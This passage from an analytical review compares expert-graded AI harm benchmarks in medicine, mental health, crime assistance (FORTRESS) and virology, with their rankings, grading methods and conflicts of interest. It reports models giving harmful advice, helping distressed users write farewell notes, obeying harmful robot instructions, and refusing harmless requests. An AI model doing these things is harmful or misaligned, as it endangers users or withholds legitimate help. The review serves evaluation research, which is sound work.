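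The change of unit probably also explains why the comparison with doing nothing reversed. If GPT-4o mini made 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases and no model made them in more than 22.2% of cases, its answers with severe errors contained at least 1.8 each on average. An answer that recommends nothing can only make errors of omission, but a model can omit the critical action and also recommend two dangerous ones. That counts as three errors, while recommending nothing counts as one, so some models could score worse than doing nothing when the test counted errors.

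When the test counts cases, it is very hard for a model to score worse than doing nothing, which fails all 37 cases with a critical action and passes the other 63. A model would have to give dangerous advice in more of those 63 cases than it gets right among the 37, and a reasonably capable model won't do that. "Better than doing nothing" is therefore a weak endorsement under the new count, though the comparison is still a useful reminder that withholding advice can also hurt patients.

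LiSA's results changed the most among the systems in both versions. In December 2025 it was level with Gemini 2.5 Flash on severe errors, and by July it was far ahead of every general model. Its fall from 11.9 errors per 100 cases to 2.9% of cases is partly due to the switch from counting errors to counting affected cases. If its errors were as concentrated in the same cases as GPT-4o mini's, 11.9 errors would have affected about 7% of cases. The rest of the fall may come from improvements to the tool or from the new grading, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Among the general models, Google lost the lead on severe errors to OpenAI.

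Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reported on the July version but gave the omission share as 76.6%, which is the older December figure. The article also refers to 1,100 real cases, but 1,000 of those are altered copies.

### Models tested since July

The researchers also run a public leaderboard. A developer who wants to be listed gives them access to a running system, and they send it the cases with the standard prompt. Someone on the team reviews the results before they appear. A full run on a large model costs roughly $125 to $400, according to ARISE.

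The list of tested systems keeps growing. Lazarus names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models in the mid-July comparison, and in November 2026 the medical news company Medscape announced a strong result for its own AI on what it called NOHARM v2. But in December, Klaus and MacCarthy still relied on the July paper, in which GPT-5.5 was the best general model. That paper's tests ran in May and June, before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, so a hospital choosing among the newest general models can't use the paper's ranking directly.

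A leaderboard result also may not match what a doctor gets from the product. The researchers typed about a tenth of the tasks by hand into a range of clinical AI products. Every product with results from both methods did worse when the tasks were typed in than when they were sent through the automated connection. The two rounds of testing happened at different times, which might explain some of the gap.

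### Objections to the test

The grader can count implied advice as missing. Suppose a model answers the nivolumab case with a tryptase test and "see an allergist urgently, before any further treatment". Most doctors would take that to mean withholding the next dose. Under the invented ratings above, the answer earns full marks if the grader counts that as advice to withhold the dose, and zero if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may count an unstated action as an omission, and they call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". They argue in the grader's defence that it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

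That reply covers actions of every kind, whereas the severe-error rate depends on a small number of critical ones. The length penalty adds to the problem, because a model has to spell everything out and still keep its answer short. Strict grading can be justified, since a tired doctor may miss what an answer only implies. But some of the measured omissions probably reflect writing style, so a terse model could look more dangerous than it is.

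The researchers chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 for stability and had no medical basis for them. They tried many combinations, looked for a region where small changes in the weights barely altered the ranking, and took the lowest weights that met their standard of stability. Nobody showed that missing a critical test is 24 times as bad as missing a mildly useful one. However, the ranking hardly depends on the details of the formula. It has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from a version that doesn't zero the score for severe errors, and of −0.96 with the severe-error rate alone. The order of the systems is therefore fairly secure against this objection, but the absolute scores are not, and an F1 of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the advice is safe.

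Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools. This suggests that part of the clinical tools' advantage comes from their developers having already set them up to give thorough plans, which a hospital could partly reproduce by writing better instructions for a general model. This setup can't explain the whole advantage, because the clinical tools as a group stayed ahead of the four best general models under every prompt the researchers tried.

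A less obvious weakness is that language models wrote the list of possible actions. Physicians checked every action on the list, but precision counts only recommendations that match it. A newer model may therefore go unpenalized for a dangerous suggestion that none of the original eight models made, and it gets no credit for a good suggestion missing from the list. This matters more as new models differ more from the 2024 and 2025 systems that supplied the list.

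The researchers acknowledge that the ratings reflect the habits of academic medical centres. They tried to limit this by assigning specialists from different institutions to the same case where they could, and by revising recommendations that were too specific to one hospital. But all the cases come from Stanford's patients. A doctor in a rural clinic might reasonably skip a test that requires a day's travel, and that could count as harm under the rubric. Because a single rejection excludes a case, the test also probably underrepresents problems on which specialists disagree, where a doctor may most want a second opinion.

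The July study can't show how often chatbots give the public harmful advice. Klaus and MacCarthy read its results as a warning about public use, since even the best general model gave potentially harmful advice in almost one case in ten, but the cases were questions that had puzzled a primary care doctor, written by doctors in medical language. Most people's health questions are easier and much less precisely worded, so the rate for the public could be lower or higher. Wu and colleagues caution against reading their harm rates as rates of real clinical events, and say the findings may not apply to hospital inpatients or to straightforward visits.

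Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, which is also on the leaderboard, disputed Doximity's score and told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. He also pointed out that the study had not been peer reviewed. Nadler has an obvious interest, but a repeat test would be a problem if a system had stored the cases. The researchers asked the clinical tools' developers for connections that retain no data, kept part of the test private and flagged the systems they tested after releasing sample cases. They also looked for signs of memorisation and found none.

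Two of the leading authors consult for companies whose models they tested. Adam Rodman, one of three senior authors, consults for Google DeepMind as a visiting researcher, and David Wu, one of two first authors, is a paid consultant for Meta. The grader also runs on Google's models, which might favour answers in a style like their own. The paper discloses both ties and states that the funders had no role in the study. When the researchers replaced the reviewing model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreement with physicians hardly changed. The July results don't suggest favouritism either, since OpenAI had the best general model and Meta had the worst.

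## Whether other medical safety tests rank models the same way

If NOHARM measures how safe a system's medical advice is, other tests of medical advice should rank roughly the same systems highest. On NOHARM, the four clinical tools made fewer severe errors than any general model. The most widely publicised comparison, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite order, with three general models ahead of both clinical tools tested.

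### General models against clinical tools

The study appeared in Nature Medicine in June. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two medical AI tools, OpenEvidence (one of the four tools in the NOHARM study) and UpToDate Expert AI (from the publisher of a reference work for doctors). The researchers started with 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

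The journal's reviewers objected that both tests are public, which raises the risk that models were trained on them. They also questioned the grading, because OpenAI made HealthBench, the only grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and an OpenAI model was among the top performers. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers reply that they replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added a third test, graded by physicians.

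For that test, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT. Three of 12 physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system wrote it. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17, slightly below the free AI summaries in Google Search (3.27), which the researchers included for comparison. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

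Contamination can't explain that result, because the questions were never public. But the ratings mostly measure answer quality and only partly measure harm. The physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented facts, and the six systems didn't differ significantly on those flags, though 100 questions would reveal only a large difference. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so poor clarity explains a good part of its deficit.

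The reviewers also objected that the researchers reached the general models through an API, an automated connection for software, but typed the questions into the clinical tools by hand in a browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answer. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The difference may matter a lot, since every product that Wu and colleagues tested both ways for NOHARM did worse when they typed the tasks in. But doctors use the browser version too, so a hospital may care more about that result.

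Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence. Physicians saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy and four other qualities, with ties allowed. For each system, the researchers subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. The accuracy scores were +24.7 for OpenEvidence (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

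| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Clinicians using a private version of GPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored alone | Two answers compared |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | API |
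| Top system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |
| Bottom system | UpToDate Expert AI | GPT-5.5 |

In both studies, the questions came from a source that favored the winning side. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use the two kinds of product for different purposes. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior authors, said in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, questions collected from either product will suit that product.

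That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench questions and still disagreed. On 187 of these questions, Feng's physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy, while Vishwanath's panel of AI graders scored it at least 14 points below every general model. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models don't fully explain the reversal either. The main remaining differences are how each study accessed OpenEvidence and how it graded the answers.

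Both studies have also faced questions about conflicts of interest. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company collected their data. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among the physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

OpenEvidence has also demanded that Nature Medicine retract the other study. According to Spichak, the company claims that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the results and says they disclosed their interests as the journal requires. Kucharski writes in *Benchmark bickering* that the company also publicly called the benchmarks contaminated. That objection doesn't apply to the private NYU questions.

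The order of the general models also changes between tests. GPT-5.5 was NOHARM's best general model in July but came last on all five qualities in Feng's study. Answer length probably explains some of the difference. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system, including GPT-5.5, won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. NOHARM penalizes long answers, so a hospital that wants brief ones has reason to give more weight to its ranking of these models.

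### Different rankings within one test

Studies can disagree because they differ in questions, graders and access. Comparing parts of a single test removes some of these differences. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ten systems on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test with three levels.

| Level | What the system receives | Items | Lowest to highest score |
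|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | A clear clinical question with the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | A full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

On guideline knowledge, only seven questions separated the best system from the worst. Scores varied more on the other two levels, standardised scenarios and laboratory reports, but the two ranked the systems differently. OpenEvidence was seventh on the scenarios and first on the reports, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, ranked highest across the two, coming first on the scenarios and second on the reports.

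The rank correlation between these two levels was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.73. A system's place on one level was a poor guide to its place on the other, though ten systems are too few to show whether the two abilities are unrelated. The researchers also used OpenEvidence through a browser, and it still led on the laboratory reports, so browser access alone doesn't necessarily lead to a low rank for a clinical tool.

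The low scores on the laboratory reports are partly due to the rubric. Some criteria required the answer to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked for an interpretation of the case. A correct answer without a citation lost those points, and an answer based on an equivalent American guideline may have lost them too.

All ten systems scored between 0.962 and 0.988 on Med Evidence Bench's separate safety score, which measures whether an answer avoids listed errors, such as changing a laboratory value or misusing a threshold. Most of these are errors of commission. In NOHARM most severe errors were omissions, so a score that gives omissions little weight will make almost every model look safe. Zhao and colleagues warn that their high safety scores don't mean the answers would be safe in clinical use.

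### Criteria that physicians agree on

HealthBench also has two subsets. The Consensus version keeps only the 34 criteria that at least two physicians validated. The Hard version consists of 1,000 conversations chosen because leading models did badly on them. In 2025 OpenAI published a chart of seven of its models' scores on the full test and both subsets.

| Model | Full HealthBench (%) | Hard (%) | Consensus (%) |
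|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

Five of the seven models scored between 90.0% and 92.8% on Consensus, but between 4.0% and 31.6% on Hard. The full test and Hard rank the models identically. Consensus has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with either, mainly because the two open-weight gpt-oss models do much worse on it.

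Designers of harm tests may have to choose between criteria that experts trust and criteria that spread the scores out. Physicians easily agree on basics, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, but medical texts repeat these constantly, so models probably learn them early. Harder criteria separate the models better, but physicians may disagree about some of them, and a model can then lose points for not matching one doctor's preferences. Scores on Hard are also low partly because OpenAI picked conversations that models had failed.

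Consensus is still useful even though models score high on it. Its criteria are arguably the most important ones, and gpt-oss-20b failed them 17.4% of the time, more than twice as often as o3 at 7.2%. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own hardware should take that gap seriously, even though gpt-oss-20b beats o1 on Hard.

Newer models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives scores, adjusted for answer length, for four models used in ChatGPT.

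| Model | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |

The four models are within a point of one another on Consensus and 21 points apart on HealthBench Professional.

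OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores, but Inspect Evals' run of HealthBench allows a rough estimate. That run had a standard error of about 0.02 (2 points) on 250 conversations. If scores vary as much from one conversation to the next in the other versions, a gap between two models is unlikely to be due to the choice of conversations alone when it exceeds about 1.2 points on the full test, 2.8 on Hard and 3.8 on Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant is well above these thresholds on all three, but its 2.7-point lead over Luna on Hard is borderline.

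The top three models on Professional in OpenAI's September table are GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the same margin, their scores are too close to tell apart, but all three are well ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These margins don't cover differences in how a tester runs the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% in the September table and 54.0% in the August document, which covers a separate ChatGPT version of the model. That 6.5-point gap is larger than the gap among the top three models. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% in the Nature Medicine study, far above any full HealthBench score in OpenAI's two tables. Vishwanath and colleagues used only single-message prompts and a different grading method, which may explain the higher score. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only within one run.

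### Other ways of measuring harm

Some tests score safety separately from effectiveness. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), which has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 hospital departments, developed with 32 specialists. Seventeen measures concern safety, such as catching a fatal drug interaction, and 13 concern effectiveness, such as following guidelines. Six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios than in ordinary ones.

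The two halves test different things, and more of the safety measures are all-or-nothing, so the lower safety average doesn't show that the models were more dangerous than unhelpful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores also distort both averages. It scored 0.10 on diagnosing common conditions and 0.01 on fatal drug interactions, while o3 scored 0.76 and 0.67. A leading model of that period is unlikely to have known so little, so something may have gone wrong in the run. Without Claude, the averages would be roughly 63% and 70%.

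MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scored highest on safety at 0.912, far ahead of the others. Its maker, Medlinker, employs the study's first author and several of the other researchers. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best general models in the test, was also the automated grader. Neither fact proves bias, but a hospital would want an outside team to repeat the result before relying on it.

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested whether models get the most important points right. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases, including a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. They also wrote 184 grading criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 32% to 42% of the critical criteria and 80% to 90% of the trivial ones, which the researchers call an inversion of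 clinical priority.

The evidence for an inversion is weak. There were only ten trivial criteria, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single criterion. The models met 24% to 45% of the criteria with weights of 3 and 4, about the same share as for the critical ones. Apart from the trivial criteria, the models' success hardly depended on how important a criterion was, which is still worrying in a harm test.

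The low pass rates also depend on which cases the researchers kept, since they dropped any on which the three models averaged 0.60 or more. One case, about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe asthma, supplied 38 of the 108 critical criteria, and all three models failed 33 of those. The models ruled out the drug labetalol because of her asthma, while the rubric required them to weigh its benefits against the risk. Failing to do so is a gap in reasoning, but a doctor who followed the advice and chose another suitable drug might not have harmed her. Claude averaged 0.47, GPT 0.38 and Gemini 0.37, but Ismail and colleagues say that five cases can't support conclusions about the ranking.

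A cancer test with many more questions left most of its leading models tied. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 treatment decisions, 1,586 from American cancer guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. A fixed program, not a language model, scored the answers. On the guideline questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 37.2%, and the next five models, which scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, were statistically tied.

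For 42.1% of the questions, none of the nine models answered correctly, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have failed. That share was 35.7% for the guideline questions and 66.4% for the case reports. In the case reports, the "correct" answer was the treatment the patient received. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could recommend the standard treatment and still be marked wrong. The guideline figure is the better measure of what models can't do, though it too depends on a program that matches the wording of free-text answers.

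Models that tied on accuracy differed in how often they made harmful decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to unsafe actions three to five times as often as the other seven models, typically by choosing a treatment when they should have asked for missing information. GPT-5.5 was nevertheless in the group that tied on accuracy.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested a different kind of safety by giving 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issuing 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models.

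This is closer to a refusal test than to an expert-graded harm test, because the right response is usually to decline and no physicians graded the responses. The two researchers checked 45 responses themselves. They also gave each model harmless versions of the instructions to check whether it refused indiscriminately. Larger and newer open-weight models did better. Medical training gave no significant overall benefit in 14 comparisons between a medical model and the general model it was built on. This is consistent with the clinical tools' lead on NOHARM, since looking up guidelines may improve advice without making a model better at refusing a harmful order.

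### Which tests separate the leading models

| Test | Does it separate leading general models from one another? | Clearest difference it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Physician ratings, Vishwanath and colleagues | No | General models ahead of two clinical tools |
| Physician comparisons, Feng and colleagues | Partly: GPT-5.5 behind Claude and Gemini, which tied | OpenEvidence ahead of general models |
| HealthBench Consensus | Barely | gpt-oss-20b behind the rest |
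| HealthBench Hard and Professional | Partly: the larger gaps exceed the rough margin | Newer models ahead of older ones |
| Med Evidence Bench, guideline and safety scores | No | None |
| Med Evidence Bench, open-ended scenarios | Apparently, but in an order that changes with the level | Medical systems ahead overall |
| CSEDB | Partly: o3 and DeepSeek-R1 close together, others behind | MedGPT ahead of general models |
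| Five-case comparison | Too few cases to tell | Easy criteria against all others |
| Cancer decisions | Partly: one leader, then five tied | Gemini models behind |
| Robotic health attendants | The main analysis compares groups | Proprietary models ahead of open-weight ones |

Several of these tests separate leading models but rank them in different orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the highest average score from the NYU physicians, tied with Claude in Feng's study, and came last of nine models on the cancer guidelines test. Its lead at NYU was small enough to be noise, but noise doesn't explain its last place on the cancer test.

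The evidence is somewhat more consistent for medical systems as a group. They came out ahead in NOHARM, Feng's study, Med Evidence Bench and CSEDB, and behind in the Nature Medicine study. But a company with a product in the comparison helped run two of the four favourable studies, and Med Evidence Bench included only two medical systems. "Medical system" also covers both tools that look up articles and models with extra medical training, so a good result for one kind is weak evidence about the other.

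Until someone runs the same versions of the same models through several of these tests, a hospital has better reason to trust a test whose questions resemble those its doctors ask than an average across tests. Feng's comparison is the closer match for a service that answers quick drug questions, while NOHARM is closer for one that reviews difficult referrals. NOHARM also counts missed actions, a danger that several of the other safety scores barely measure.

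## Expert-graded harm tests outside medicine

Most medical tests leave the leading general models tied or rank them in conflicting orders, and clinician-built tests of mental-health conversation give similar results. FORTRESS, which tests whether models help with crimes and attacks, separates the top-scoring models, but its scores are harder to interpret. In biology, specialists write tests on which a high score is a cause for concern.

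### Mental-health conversation

The widest comparison is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which covers 33 models from 14 providers. A language model plays the patient in 200 cases, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and talks with each model for up to 20 turns. An automated grader then applies a 47-part rubric. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations to calibrate the grader.

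The researchers tested many models under several settings, which gave 125 entries. Overall scores ranged from 81.19 to 98.96 out of 100, and only 0.01 points separated the leading entries. The test is saturated, and using more dangerous cases doesn't fix this, because the average score was 96.38 on cases of imminent danger, compared with 96.81 on low-severity cases.

The models still differ widely on one part of the rubric, risk exploration. It measures whether a model asks about a danger it has noticed, for example how immediate it is and what might protect the person. Scores on it ranged from 22.1 to 93.1, while the average for clinical judgement was 99.8. The weaker models often sounded supportive but skipped essential questions. NOHARM found something similar in medicine, where most severe errors were omissions.

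OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first overall, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the two risk dimensions combined. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, played the patients and graded the conversations, and one of the lead authors has since moved to OpenAI. The gap between the top models is too small for their order or these ties to OpenAI to matter much. A clinic may learn more from the tests of different instructions. Adding therapeutic instructions raised the risk score of IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro by 17.91 points but lowered the score in 37 of 61 matched comparisons, so the clinic should test the exact set-up it plans to use.

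The leading models also tie on a test where they score much lower. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, which three clinicians helped identify, and graded the responses using the original physicians' criteria. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.610 and 0.627, a statistical tie. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176, so the test easily separates strong models from very weak ones. The top scores have stagnated even though more than a third of the scale is unused.

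Newer models didn't always do better. Kimi K3 scored 5.9 points below Kimi K2.6, a clear drop, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.4 points below GPT-5.5, which is borderline.

Claude Fable 5, which led on K-Bench's risk score, came sixth here with 0.591. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different things. The clinicians classed only 19 of the 610 conversations as mainly about suicide or self-harm, and 112 as about mental health around pregnancy and birth. A good HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a crisis.

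*CounselBench* shows how much a ranking can depend on what the experts count as harm. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental-health professionals rate answers to 100 real questions from a public counselling forum. Meta's Llama 3.3 got the best overall rating, 4.29 out of 5, but in 14% of their ratings of its answers, the professionals flagged medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. The figure was 7% for GPT-4 and 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Therapists' answers from the forum did worst on both measures, at 2.60 and 17%.

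Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six failures, 20 for each. Five others judged whether nine models' answers contained the targeted failure.

| Failure | GPT-5 | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific medication | 47% | 0 to 10% |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 85% | 20 to 65% |
| Speculates about medical symptoms | 60% | 15 to 50% |
| Is judgmental | 5% | 5 to 25% |
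| Is apathetic | 15% | 5 to 70% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 15% | 25 to 40% |

GPT-5 was the worst of the nine models on each of the first three failures and had the lowest combined rate on the last three. Each failure was tested with 20 questions, so one answer changes a rate by about five percentage points, but the gap on medication is far larger. Whether GPT-5 is the most dangerous model or one of the better ones depends on how bad it is to suggest, for example, a mindfulness exercise to a stranger. The professionals thought such techniques need tailoring and supervision. The same suggestion might score well on HealthBench, which gives many of its points for completeness.

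Spring Health, a mental-health care company, led the development of VERA-MH with clinicians and suicide-prevention experts. As Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*, a language model plays 100 users, 90 of whom have some level of suicide risk. An automated grader works through up to 35 questions about each conversation, starting with the worst failures. It rates the chatbot separately on five dimensions, including whether it asks directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guides the user to human care. The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm and not relevant.

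The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They gave each model 20 numbers instead of one score, which they concede makes the models harder to compare. In February 2026, Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* reported "meaningful differences" between major models but gave no figures.

Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports a single score for its own product in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*. The score was 76 out of 100 at first and rose to 82 after the company changed the product in response to the test. Mathew also says the product outperformed general chatbots. An outside team should use the open-source code to repeat the comparison, because the company led the work on the test and sells the winning product.

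Other tests suggest that models now handle obvious danger well and subtle danger less well. Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide risk and built a second test on eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally did better with explicit suicide risk than with less obvious cases. The nonprofit Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while urging the user to seek support, so a rubric that only checks for a crisis line could pass some of these replies.

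K-Bench, HealthBench-Psych and VERA-MH all rely on automated graders, although Li and colleagues found that such graders missed safety problems the professionals had flagged.

### FORTRESS and the two ways to fail

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard tests how models respond when the danger comes from the user. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had experienced testers write more than 1,000 requests for harmful help, of which 500 are public. The requests cover three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity.

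Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each request, asking whether a reply contains particular pieces of usable help. Three automated graders (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) decide each answer by majority vote. A reply that gets a yes on two of five questions scores 40%. The model's risk score is its average over all the requests, and lower is better.

A model could get a perfect risk score of zero by refusing everything, so Scale AI pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan for one. A second score measures the share of 500 harmless requests that the model refuses.

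| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

On risk alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best of these five, but its lead over o3 is within the margins of error. It also refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as o3, so o3 would probably have been the better choice for a security researcher or a history teacher.

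Among recent models, GPT 6.2 Astra has a FORTRESS risk score of 13.43 ± 1.35, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 ± 1.87 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60 ± 1.92. These margins overlap, so the test doesn't clearly separate the three. It does separate them from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which scores worse at 21.25 ± 1.88. The top of the leaderboard is also spread out, from 5.78 ± 1.26 for the first of the 96 entries to 9.48 ± 1.34 for the fifth, so FORTRESS has not saturated as the simpler refusal tests have.

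Newer models don't necessarily score better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, has a slightly lower risk score than Astra, which ranks 16th. The best score has improved only modestly since September 2025, when it was 8.24 ± 1.93.

Some companies run a filter that can block requests before the model sees them. Scale AI gives a blocked harmful request a risk of zero but doesn't count a blocked harmless request as a refusal, so a company whose filter blocked everything would get a perfect result on both scores. No company filters everything, but a broad filter could make a product look both safer and more helpful than it is.

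It is also hard to tell from a risk score how dangerous a model is. A score of 13 could mean that the model gave complete help with 13% of the requests, or that it revealed about an eighth of the listed details on every request. The first model would worry a security agency much more. NOHARM deals with a similar problem by weighting errors by severity, while FORTRESS counts every question equally.

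### Biology tests on which a high score is a warning

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The test is still relevant to safety because much of the difficulty in working with viruses is practical, and someone trying to make a weapon would need the same know-how. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test takes the same approach to pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the AI model Beam.

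In an expert-graded harm test, experts usually judge what would happen if someone acted on an answer. In these virology tests, they only decide which answer is correct. The same answer could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, so a high score shows that a model has knowledge that could be misused, but not that it would share this knowledge with the wrong person. FORTRESS tests whether it would, and a model could do well on both by knowing a lot of virology and refusing to help anyone misuse it. Conversely, a model may look ignorant because it refuses virology questions out of caution.

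The *Beam* report cautions that the Virology Capabilities Test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and manual skill.

Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't require images, so a model could beat them and still score far below the maximum. That would be alarming, but it wouldn't mean the test was saturated. The experts' score alone isn't enough to tell whether the leading models are now tied near the top.

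Saturation would also matter to developers, but for a different reason than it does to a hospital choosing a model. If models all scored near the top of a virology test, developers could no longer use it to show that a model knows too little to be dangerous. They would have to rely instead on evidence about safeguards, or on studies of what people can do with the model's help.

### Guidelines, harm scales and real cases

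| | Medicine (NOHARM) | Mental health | FORTRESS | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Possible harm from recommended and missing actions | How safely a chatbot responds to distress or risk | Usable help with harmful requests | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Who grades the answers | Automated grader | Professionals in CounselBench, mostly automated graders elsewhere | Three automated graders | Scored for accuracy |
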